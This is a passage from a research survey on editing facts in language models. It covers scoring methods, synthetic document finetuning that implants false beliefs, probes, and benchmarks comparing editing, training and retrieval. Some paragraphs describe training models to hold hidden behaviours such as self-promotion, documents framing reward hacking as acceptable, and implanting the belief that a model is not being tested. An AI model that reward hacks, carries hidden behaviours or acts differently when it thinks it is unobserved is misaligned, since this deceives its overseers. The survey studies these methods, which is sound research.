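| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model write its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop cutting the answer short | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The judge lowered the average by about 7 points, and each of the other changes lowered it by 17 to 20. These effects depend on each other. Without an instruction, FT-M still scored 100 percent when the model wrote its own answer, but only 20.2 percent when the test no longer cut that answer short. The instruction seems to help models stop writing on their own.

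Some of the drop comes from poor writing more than missing knowledge. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. The judge's instructions treat repeated answers as incorrect, although a user would still learn the right name. Other models added false or irrelevant statements, which are a more serious problem.

GRACE's score fell the most, with reliability on QAEdit dropping from 98.3 to 1.2 percent on Llama 2 7B Chat. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model continuing with false information after the right answer. Their controlled tests on Llama 3 8B support this for the original prompt, where GRACE scored 99.2 percent when the output was cut to the length of the correct answer and 30.1 percent when it wasn't. But when an instruction was added to the prompt, GRACE scored 0.3 percent even with the cut, so the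 right answer was missing before any extra text. The instruction probably moves the question's hidden state outside the radius of GRACE's stored key.

Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence. Under realistic scoring, reliability averaged about 9 percent across the six editors. FT-M averaged 40.5 percent, and the other five averaged less than 3 percent. The usual scoring also hid much of this failure. On Llama 2, WISE scored 80.2 percent under the usual scoring and 19.5 percent under the realistic scoring.

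### What locality scores miss

Scoring can also hide damage to other knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, criticized tests that compare an edited model's answers with a dataset's answers. They gave 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct and found three problems:

- The model's answer agreed with the dataset's on only about 33 percent of the questions. On the rest, the test can't tell whether an edit preserved what the model knew.
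- Even when the answers agreed in meaning, they matched word for word only 0.5 percent of the time. "MIT" doesn't match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- When the answers disagreed, teacher forcing still gave the model credit for 37.6 percent of the tokens. After "Massachusetts", for instance, "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess.

CounterFact's test is too lenient in another way. When an edit changes someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT, the test checks that the model still assigns Illinois a higher probability than MIT for another employee there. The edit may pass even if the model now assigns some third employer the highest probability for that other employee.

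Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself before and after the edit. For each unrelated question, they take the k most probable next tokens from each version and calculate

overlap = (number of tokens in both lists) / k

They tested this measure by varying λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old associations. As they lowered λ from 1.5 million to 150, the share of zsRE questions with the same most probable next token as before editing fell from 82.6 to 29.4 percent. The teacher-forced locality score rose from 39.4 to 42.9 percent. Both figures were above the unedited model's 38.5, so someone relying on that score would conclude that the edits had done no harm.

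The usual scores also ranked editors inconsistently across datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on zsRE and on CounterFact, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.10 for the usual locality scores and 0.82 for the new measures. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than MEMIT under teacher forcing (45.3 percent against 43.3), but it left the most probable next token unchanged on only 32.6 percent of questions, compared with 46.0 percent for MEMIT.

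The new measure may exaggerate the damage because it uses only the first token after the question. That token changes if a model switches from answering in a sentence to giving only a name, even if the fact stays the same. Editing on short answers could cause this switch, which would also help explain why the edited models matched zsRE's short answers more often. Comparing the meaning of whole answers would avoid this problem but miss smaller changes in the probabilities.

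### Scoring since QAEdit

Later papers have only partly adopted the stricter tests. In 2026, Ren and colleagues used free generation and a judge, while Ma, Chen and colleagues still counted matching tokens. Liu and colleagues mention the argument for using a judge but take their measures of editing success from AlphaEdit. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the EasyEdit toolkit and the KnowEdit benchmark still scored portability with teacher forcing.

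The choice of scoring changes how the editors rank. On QAEdit with Llama 2, WISE and GRACE ranked second and third of six under the usual scoring but fifth and sixth under the realistic scoring. MEMIT rose from last to third.

Free generation can also make editing look better, particularly on multi-step questions. Ye and colleagues asked edited models such questions in ordinary chat messages, without telling them to reason. A second language model scored each answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0 to 100. Qwen3.5 9B scored 6.4 before editing, 65.8 after ROME edits and 60.8 after MEMIT edits. With ROME, 56.7 percent of answers got full marks and 24.2 percent got zero.

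Their explanation is that a current chat model can combine facts by itself if it has room to do so. If each relation is a function, the question about Stern's husband becomes

birthplace(husband(Stern)) = birthplace(Horacio Coppola) = Buenos Aires

The edit changes only the inner function, which is the first of the two steps. A model that must give the city immediately has to do both steps internally, but a model that first writes "Horacio Coppola" then only has to answer an ordinary question about where he was born. Ye and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of the correct answers from the model with ROME edits took the steps in this order.

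The ranking of editors changed here too. On Mistral 7B, MEND did best of four editors on an older multi-step test, which counts how often a model wrongly repeats the inserted answer. MEND scored only 21.6 on the chat test, compared with 64.6 for ROME.

These results don't settle how well edited models reason. Ren and colleagues also let models write freely, but measured a portability of only 18 percent after single ROME edits to a reasoning model. They used a different model and different questions, and their judge gave no partial marks. Running both sets of questions on the same edited models, with the same judge, would show how much of the gap comes from the test.

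## Whether a new fact replaces the old belief

An edited model can give the new answer when asked directly and still use the old one elsewhere. Suppose someone edits a model to say that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the new fact has replaced the old one, the model should also use 450°F in recipes, predict that ovens will wear out sooner and defend the new temperature when a user objects. Researchers usually test this with false facts, because the model has already learned a competing answer.

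Anthropic researchers developed an early set of such tests. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, extended the tests to measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. They used 24 false facts in four classes:

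| Class | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

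Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The descriptions settled questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's messages) to persuade the model of the fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
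- **Weight editing.** A language model split the description into single-sentence claims, each with a subject, an old object and a new one. AlphaEdit then wrote the claims into the weights.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).** A language model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed the fact was true, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

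Like EntiGraph, SDF is continual pretraining on generated text, but SDF's text contradicts what the model has learned. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact. Each document began with a marker that didn't count towards the loss, which taught the model to bring up the fact mainly after that marker. Models trained without the marker and the web pages sometimes mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions.

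### Use in distant contexts

Three tests checked whether the models used a fact when the question didn't mention it. For the cake fact, the models had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions) of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better.

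Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, though less so with egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and giving it many rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. The format of the edits explains part of this. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but the extra words in a longer claim make the key that AlphaEdit uses for the subject less precise. The result is therefore better evidence about editing whole stories than about changing a single fact such as Stern's marriage.

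With SDF, paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on indirect questions, where the model had to apply the fact elsewhere.

### Challenges and longer reasoning

Prompting looked much weaker when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact. In the third, Claude argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while SDF models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious facts.

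One false fact was that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52 to 48 percent, when they actually rejected it. When the opposing model argued that such a narrow win couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, the SDF model defended its account and cited high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic".

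For egregiously false facts, the results depended on the test. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described gravity as following an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. This comparison was the strictest of their four behavioural tests, and scores on it fell steadily as the facts became less plausible.

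Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts would take hold. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60 percent of the variance in most of their measures. Asking the model to rate a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less useful. Plausible facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while egregious ones continued to benefit from additional documents. *Layer of Truth* found that small amounts of false text in continual pretraining can reverse a model's factual beliefs.

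Success with events after the model's training cutoff is weak evidence that a new fact replaces an old belief, because the model had no old answer about those events. Even before editing, the model tended to favour the false versions, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were often surprising.

More reasoning did little to weaken belief in implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, which writes out its reasoning, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Its belief in the facts didn't consistently fall as the reasoning grew to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. It switched between the old and new facts partway through in 10 percent of cases or fewer. In one response about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F, so the old fact was still available to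 the model but no longer determined the answer. Slocum and colleagues caution that future models may be better trained to question their own beliefs.

### What probes can and can't show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state. For a hidden state h, it calculates

score = w · h + b

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Researchers train the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements about the categories of real things, such as whether a name belongs to a company or an artist. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false.

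Most facts implanted by prompting or synthetic document finetuning (SDF) passed this test, but the most egregiously false ones did not. Prompted models often dropped the same facts when challenged. Passing therefore doesn't show that the old belief has gone, because a persuasive prompt is enough to change the result.

Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. Among those implanted with SDF, however, it missed all the false events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five before it. Those three are better evidence of replacement because the model already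 had an old answer for them.

A probe may detect a falsehood that the model does not disbelieve. In this invented example, the first number in the hidden state tracks truth, and the second tracks how surprising the training text made the fact sound. Both probes have b = 0.

| Statement | Hidden state | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
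| Ordinary false statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted false statement | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Both probes classify the ordinary statements correctly, but they disagree about the implanted one. The second probe gives it a negative score only because of the surprising text. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Slocum and colleagues found that the direction of a probe of this kind partly matched features that distinguish normal from unusual things, and that the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. The 20 implanted true facts help rule out traces that all synthetic text leaves, but not traces specific to text about false facts.

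A probe also shows only that a hidden state contains some information, not that later layers use it to produce the answer.

### Synthetic documents in 2026

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested it on new facts. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the tag or prompt as its source.

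On simple questions, the belief rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. These beliefs failed under pressure more often than those from separate SDF runs. Training worked less well for events after the cutoff, because the model had no other information about them and tended to attribute the fact to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state in the middle of the network points towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly when the tag contained a false fact than when there was no fact. In the trained model, these words appeared about as strongly for a false fact as for a true one.

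Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised belief rates on several tests, but the results are harder to interpret because, as they acknowledge, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

SDF can also change beliefs unintentionally. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained Qwen3 14B on synthetic documents meant to give it hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 percent, and the probability it assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, being real rose from 3 to 53 percent. Nutter and colleagues call this "reality drift".

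Their remedy, grafting, trains the adapter on the base model, which has not had instruction training, and then adds it to the instruction-trained version. This lowered the two figures to 25 and 18 percent. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting implanted the facts slightly less strongly than ordinary SDF (82 against 93 out of 100) but avoided 73 percent of the drift towards treating made-up things as real. A masked marker like the one Slocum and colleagues used also reduced the drift, but it weakened the behaviours the training was meant to produce.

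Developers also use SDF to teach values. Anthropic uses it in Claude's alignment training, but a model may learn to describe a value without it affecting the model's behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training didn't prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward hack.

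### Reasoning that rejects the edit

Ren and colleagues found that after an edit, models that write out their reasoning could return to the old answer partway through. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in seven-billion-parameter models that take images as well as text, so an edit can contradict both the model's knowledge and the input image.

In one case, a model was edited to identify a picture of the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model scores almost perfectly under teacher forcing, because it doesn't generate any reasoning before the answer. When it generates text freely, it identifies the library correctly and rejects the edit.

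Huang and colleagues built ReasonEdit-Bench from an existing set of edits about images. It has 1,623 items whose picture is compatible with the edit and 1,070 whose picture conflicts with it, such as a film poster showing a different title. They added four measures that look beyond the final answer:

- **Schema integrity** is the share of responses that keep the required layout, with reasoning and answer in separate sections.
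- **Grounded success** requires the new answer and reasoning that explicitly relies on the new fact.
- **Edit independence** requires that an irrelevant edit affect neither the reasoning nor the answer.
- **Intermediate entity used** checks whether the reasoning on a multi-step question passes through the new fact.

A language model judges the last three. Edits failed in three ways. In "structural collapse", editing destroys the layout. Vision-R1, a reasoning model, never produced a valid layout after fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE edits. In "cognitive dissonance", the reasoning includes the new fact but then rejects it because of the picture. In "shallow internalization", the edit works only for the original input. With Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE's grounded success was 91.2 percent on the original question but 0.3 percent with a different photograph of the same subject.

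Their own method, also called CRANE, stores edits outside the model and searches for the relevant one. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 worked examples, then uses GRPO to reward reasoning that acknowledges when a picture conflicts with the edit but still follows the edit. The table gives percentages for new photographs of the edited subject, and its last column shows edit independence for unrelated images.

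| Model and method | Grounded success, compatible picture | Grounded success, conflicting picture | Edit independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1, LoRA | 73.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Vision-R1, new fact in the prompt (IKE) | 57.2 | 10.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, LoRA | 92.4 | 86.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, new fact in the prompt (IKE) | 23.7 | 6.1 | 84.5 |
| CRANE | 90.5 | 96.9 | 68.1 |

When a picture conflicts with an edit, CRANE clearly follows the edit better than the other methods do. But it starts from a model without built-in reasoning, so the result doesn't show that it would repair Vision-R1. The worked examples alone also gave 96.9 percent on conflicting pictures, and reinforcement learning mainly improved edit independence, from 50.1 to 68.1 percent. On multi-step questions with conflicting pictures, CRANE's reasoning used the new fact 96.9 percent of the time, but its final answer was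 correct only 40.8 percent.

Fine-tuned Vision-R1 had a grounded success rate of 68.7 percent on compatible pictures, although none of its responses had a valid layout. The judge must have accepted reasoning outside the proper section.

CRANE leaves the old belief in the weights and trains the model to follow a supplied fact even when the picture contradicts it. This is a stronger version of the conflict between retrieved text and memory. A model that rejects the Brasenose edit fails this test, but outside the test, a user would probably want it to rely on a clear photograph over a false caption.

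### Answers, reasoning and internal states

Replacing an old fact with a new one could mean that the model's answers change, that its reasoning changes, or that its internal state changes. Tests of these can give different results. An answer may change only for the wording used in training. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, particularly after training that rewards certain phrases. A probe's reading of the internal state depends on the examples used to train the probe.

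Two of the measures above can give opposite results for the same response. If a model answers that, according to the prompt, the building is Brasenose College, it passes Huang and colleagues' test of grounded success. It fails Sutradhar and Roger's test of belief because it names the prompt as the source. The first measure suits a system that is supposed to use stored edits, and the second comes closer to testing whether the new fact has replaced the old belief.

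Internal measures can also disagree with a model's answers. When Nutter and colleagues asked models whether things were real or fictional, SDF mainly made the models more likely to call invented things real. Linear probes on the same Qwen models mainly showed a change for real things, whose average probability of being real fell from 76 to 60 percent. The average for invented things rose only from 45 to 50 percent.

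How completely a new fact must replace the old belief depends on the use. A developer correcting a model's facts needs the model to give the new answer reliably in users' tasks. Traces of the old fact matter if they resurface in answers, which COUNTER's fail@k measures by asking repeatedly. A safety researcher who wants a model to believe that nobody is testing it needs that belief to hold up when the model scrutinizes it, and a trace of the old fact could change how the model behaves.

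*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has worked requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief. The content of the documents doesn't show whether the model believes it or is playing a role. Slocum and colleagues found that this can depend on how training presents a fact. Labelling every document as false weakened belief only in egregious facts. But when they trained the model on chats that included an instruction to pretend the fact was true, it stopped acting on the fact once they removed the instruction.

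*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested role-playing more directly, with documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though it is false. After training on these documents, the model adopted harmless claims moderately and harmful ones much less. It didn't adopt the claims at all when the same information was only in its prompt. Some of what looks like a new belief about the world may therefore be a prediction about how a model called Qwen3 would answer.

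## Comparisons of editing, training and retrieval on realistic updates

Implanted falsehoods are a good test of belief, but most updates are true facts that arrive in date order. A developer choosing between editing, training and retrieval needs a comparison of all three on the same real changes. Several studies have made such comparisons, and their rankings differ. Retrieval clearly beat the other methods in some and barely helped in the most recent, largely because the studies gave each method different material.

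### Early results

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared continual pretraining with retrieval on events in the United States from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option questions from Wikipedia passages that were newer than the models' training data. The researchers trained the models on the same passages, with or without ten paraphrases of each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

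| Model | Original | Trained on passages | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval clearly did better than training, and training the model first made retrieval slightly worse. But the comparison favored retrieval. Every question came from a single passage in the store, which made the search easy, and ten paraphrases were probably far too few for training, because accuracy rose with every increase in their number.

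*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold in 2024. Customers upload example questions with answers, and the company trains a private copy of its model on them. The researchers trained on one question-answer pair per fact for up to 30 passes, then asked about the same facts in another form: a reworded question for news and invented people, a patient's case for medical guidelines, and a programming task for renamed functions in a code library. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives percentages for the two newest OpenAI models.

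| Facts | GPT-4o mini, trained question | GPT-4o mini, new form | GPT-4o, trained question | GPT-4o, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 100 | 98 | 100 | 56 |
| Invented people | 100 | 89 | 91 | 19 |
| Medical guidelines | 96 | 54 | 72 | 30 |
| Renamed functions | 100 | 18 | 94 | 6 |

Using the facts was even harder. After GPT-4o mini learned each invented person's weight, its accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 percent on yes-or-no questions about single facts, such as whether someone weighed over 150 pounds, and fell from 37 to 30 percent on questions that compared two people. One model learned that the temperature at a baseball game on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, then gave the same answer for September 8, 2030. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did not even memorize the training questions, scoring at most 6 percent on the new facts.

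Wu and colleagues changed the prompt's instructions and layout as well as the wording of the news questions, so some of the drop on reworded questions may come from those other changes. They didn't test retrieval.

### WikiBigEdit

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a much larger benchmark, WikiBigEdit, from successive copies of the Wikidata knowledge base between February and July 2024. The process is automatic:

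1. A program compares two copies and collects the triples that are new or different, along with those that stayed the same.
2. It removes unsuitable triples, such as those where one subject and relation have several objects.
3. It pairs each changed triple with a similar one that has a different object, to test locality.
4. It links changed triples into two-step questions. For example, the podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod.
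5. Language models write the questions, reword them, and rewrite them in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

The first version has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight dated batches. A change in Wikidata doesn't always reflect a change in the world. For example, one question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who lived about 900 years ago.

The researchers tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3 8B over the eight batches, in percent.

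| Method | Edited question | Reworded | Character's voice | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

The original model's score of 46.9 probably includes partial credit, because the paper also lists 82 percent of the questions as unsolved by the tested models.

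Retrieval scored almost perfectly on the edited questions because the store contained those exact questions with their answers. The reworded questions are a better test of the search, and accuracy on those from older batches fell as the store grew and more entries competed for the two places in the prompt.

The search had more trouble with two-step questions. For example, a question about the maker of the device that gave the podcast its name doesn't mention the iPod, so the search has little to match with the second fact. The search found both facts for only 10 percent of the questions. Even when it found both, the models did only about as well as they did with one.

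Retrieval also raised accuracy on the locality questions by more than nine points, although it didn't change the model. The model may have picked up the answer format from the stored examples. If so, the gain of about five points on two-step questions could also come from the format rather than the new facts.

Ordinary LoRA training worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined. Merging made it more stable. After each batch, the researchers kept only a quarter of the change that training had made to the weights:

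w_new = 0.75 w_old + 0.25 w_trained = w_old + 0.25 (w_trained − w_old)

Each batch therefore had less effect on the facts from earlier batches. Merging also weakened learning at first, but it overtook ordinary LoRA training after about 100,000 updates.

The knowledge editors did worst. In Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, and WISE gradually returned to the unedited model's accuracy over the first 10,000 edits. Thede and colleagues concluded that current editing methods appeared unsuitable for long sequences of edits. Newer editors have weakened that conclusion. UltraEdit and StableEdit kept many of 500,000 edits from the same benchmark, although only under the more lenient token-matching score.

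### Multi-step questions about 2024

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (January 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning was more accurate than retrieval. They wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024 and tested three models whose training data ended before that year. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 25.

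| Model | Original | Continual pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning had two advantages. The fine-tuned models had practised on questions about the events in the test, because the researchers trained them on questions DeepSeek-R1 wrote and tested them on questions GPT-4 wrote from the same short passages. They also had an extra output layer trained to choose among the options, while the other methods relied on the model's probability for each option's letter.

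Much of the gain probably comes from practice with the format. On QASC, an older science benchmark, the same kind of training raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35 to 80 percent, even though most of that science was likely already in its pretraining data. A useful control would be to train on questions about different events and test on these.

The answers were also easier to retrieve than WikiBigEdit's. Each question came from a passage of about 200 tokens, so a single search result could contain every fact needed to answer it. Continual pretraining used the event articles without paraphrases, which helps to explain its small gains.

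### MedKIT: one update, six probes

Thede and three other members of the WikiBigEdit team later helped to build *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed test based on cancer research. *MedKIT* starts with 6,196 comparisons published between 1960 and 2026, extracted from HemOnc.org, a database that records how treatments compared in clinical studies. Each comparison states whether one treatment was superior to, inferior to or no different from another on one outcome, for a particular disease and stage of treatment.

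The main experiments used 283 comparisons from 2025 onward, which the models had probably not seen in training. The researchers added them in date order in 48 weekly batches, with a median of four per batch. They left out comparisons on which studies disagreed.

One update compares observation with a treatment called ITd as consolidation after second-line therapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The outcome is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse. The benchmark's printed example leaves out the result, so the result in this table, that observation was inferior, is an assumption.

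| Probe | What the prompt contains | A correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How did observation compare with ITd? | Inferior |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | Inferior |
| Reversal | How did ITd compare with observation? | Superior |
| Open comparison | The disease, stage, outcome and both treatments, with a request to summarize the evidence | A summary that favours ITd |
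| Recommendation | Only the disease and stage, with a request for drugs, doses and timing | Advice consistent with ITd being better |
| Locality | An open comparison for a different condition, usually in the same group of cancers | A summary that matches that study |

A program checks the short answers to the first three probes, with a language model as a fallback. GPT-4o grades the last three from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert each grade s to a score:

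score = (s − 1) / 4

A recommendation that mentions neither treatment normally gets a neutral score of 3, which converts to 0.5. Before any updates, the models averaged 0.47 on recommendations and 0.67 on open comparisons. No method could therefore gain more than 33 points on open comparisons. Accuracy on the short answers was 35 to 41 percent, not far above the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

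### What the updates changed

The researchers tested 12 methods on five models with four or eight billion parameters, including two adapted to medicine. The table shows the average change in points across the models, calculated from the paper's full results. LoRA-Merge and SEEKR are continual post-training methods, which train a LoRA adapter on each new batch. SEEKR also replays earlier updates.

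| Method | Recall | Paraphrase | Reversal | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −58.8 | −21.2 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | +38.6 | +20.0 | −3.1 | −0.7 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
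| BM25 retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Correct abstract in the prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 |
| Correct result in the prompt | +59.6 | +53.2 | +16.1 | +19.7 | +33.6 |

Thede and colleagues report average gains of 49 points on recall, 36 on paraphrases and 19 on reversals for continual post-training as a group, but their full results for the three methods average 59, 47 and 24. Either way, the gains are large on recall, smaller on reversals and almost zero on the open questions.

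GRACE is the clearest case of an editing method that lets a model repeat a fact but not use it. It gained 46 points on the original question but only half a point on paraphrases, similar to its results in earlier tests. MEMOIR did far better on paraphrases but gained nothing on open comparisons.

Even the gains on reversals could partly reflect memorization. About 43 percent of the benchmark's comparisons showed no difference between treatments, so their answer stays the same when the treatments are swapped. If the 283 test cases have a similar mix, a model that memorized every label and ignored the order of the treatments would still get about 43 percent of the reversals right. But the original models already scored about 40 percent, so memorization would add only about three points, and continual post-training must have taught the models something about direction.

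The last two rows of the table show that the open questions were answerable. With the correct evidence in the prompt, average gains on the five probes ranged from 16 to 60 points, and recommendations improved by 34 to 40 points. The models were much better at applying a comparison when it was in the prompt than when they had learned it from training.

### Why retrieval gained so little

BM25 found the right study among its top three results for 40 percent of the recall questions. It never did for recommendations, because those prompts don't name the treatments. If a failed search does no harm, the expected gain is the share of successful searches multiplied by the gain from having the correct abstract:

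| Probe | Right study found | Expected gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 0.40 × 27.6 = 11.0 | 11.2 |
| Paraphrase | 49% | 0.49 × 19.0 = 9.3 | −0.6 |
| Reversal | 40% | 0.40 × 23.4 = 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Open comparison | 32% | 0.32 × 18.8 = 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Recommendation | 0% | 0.00 × 39.8 = 0.0 | 0.1 |

The estimate fits the results for recall and recommendations almost exactly, but not those for the other three probes. Thede and colleagues suggest that retrieval is sensitive to the wording of the question, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the search found the right study more often for paraphrases than for the original questions.

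The other abstracts in the prompt may have misled the models, or there may have been a technical fault. With Qwen3 4B, BM25, vector search and IKE (which puts past edits in the prompt) each changed accuracy on reversals by 0.0 points. Adding text to hundreds of prompts would normally change at least a few answers, so it is worth checking whether the text reached the model on these probes. Until someone does, the recall result is the most reliable evidence about retrieval in this experiment.

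An agent that wrote its own search queries and could search twice found more of the right studies but was not much more accurate. It often retrieved a study of the right disease at the wrong stage, or with a different comparison treatment. Sometimes it found the right study but failed to work out which treatment had done better. Cancer studies are hard to search because hundreds of abstracts share most of their vocabulary, and a small difference determines which one answers the question.

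### Forgetting and damage

To measure retention, the researchers kept a growing sample of earlier updates and tested on it after every second batch. The scores below are changes from the original model, in points, averaged over the recall, paraphrase and reversal questions. GRACE starts so low because of this averaging.

| Method | Just after the update | On earlier updates |
|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | +46.8 | +16.7 |
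| LoRA-Merge | +38.7 | +15.6 |
| SEEKR | +51.0 | +30.3 |
| GRACE | +10.9 | +13.3 |

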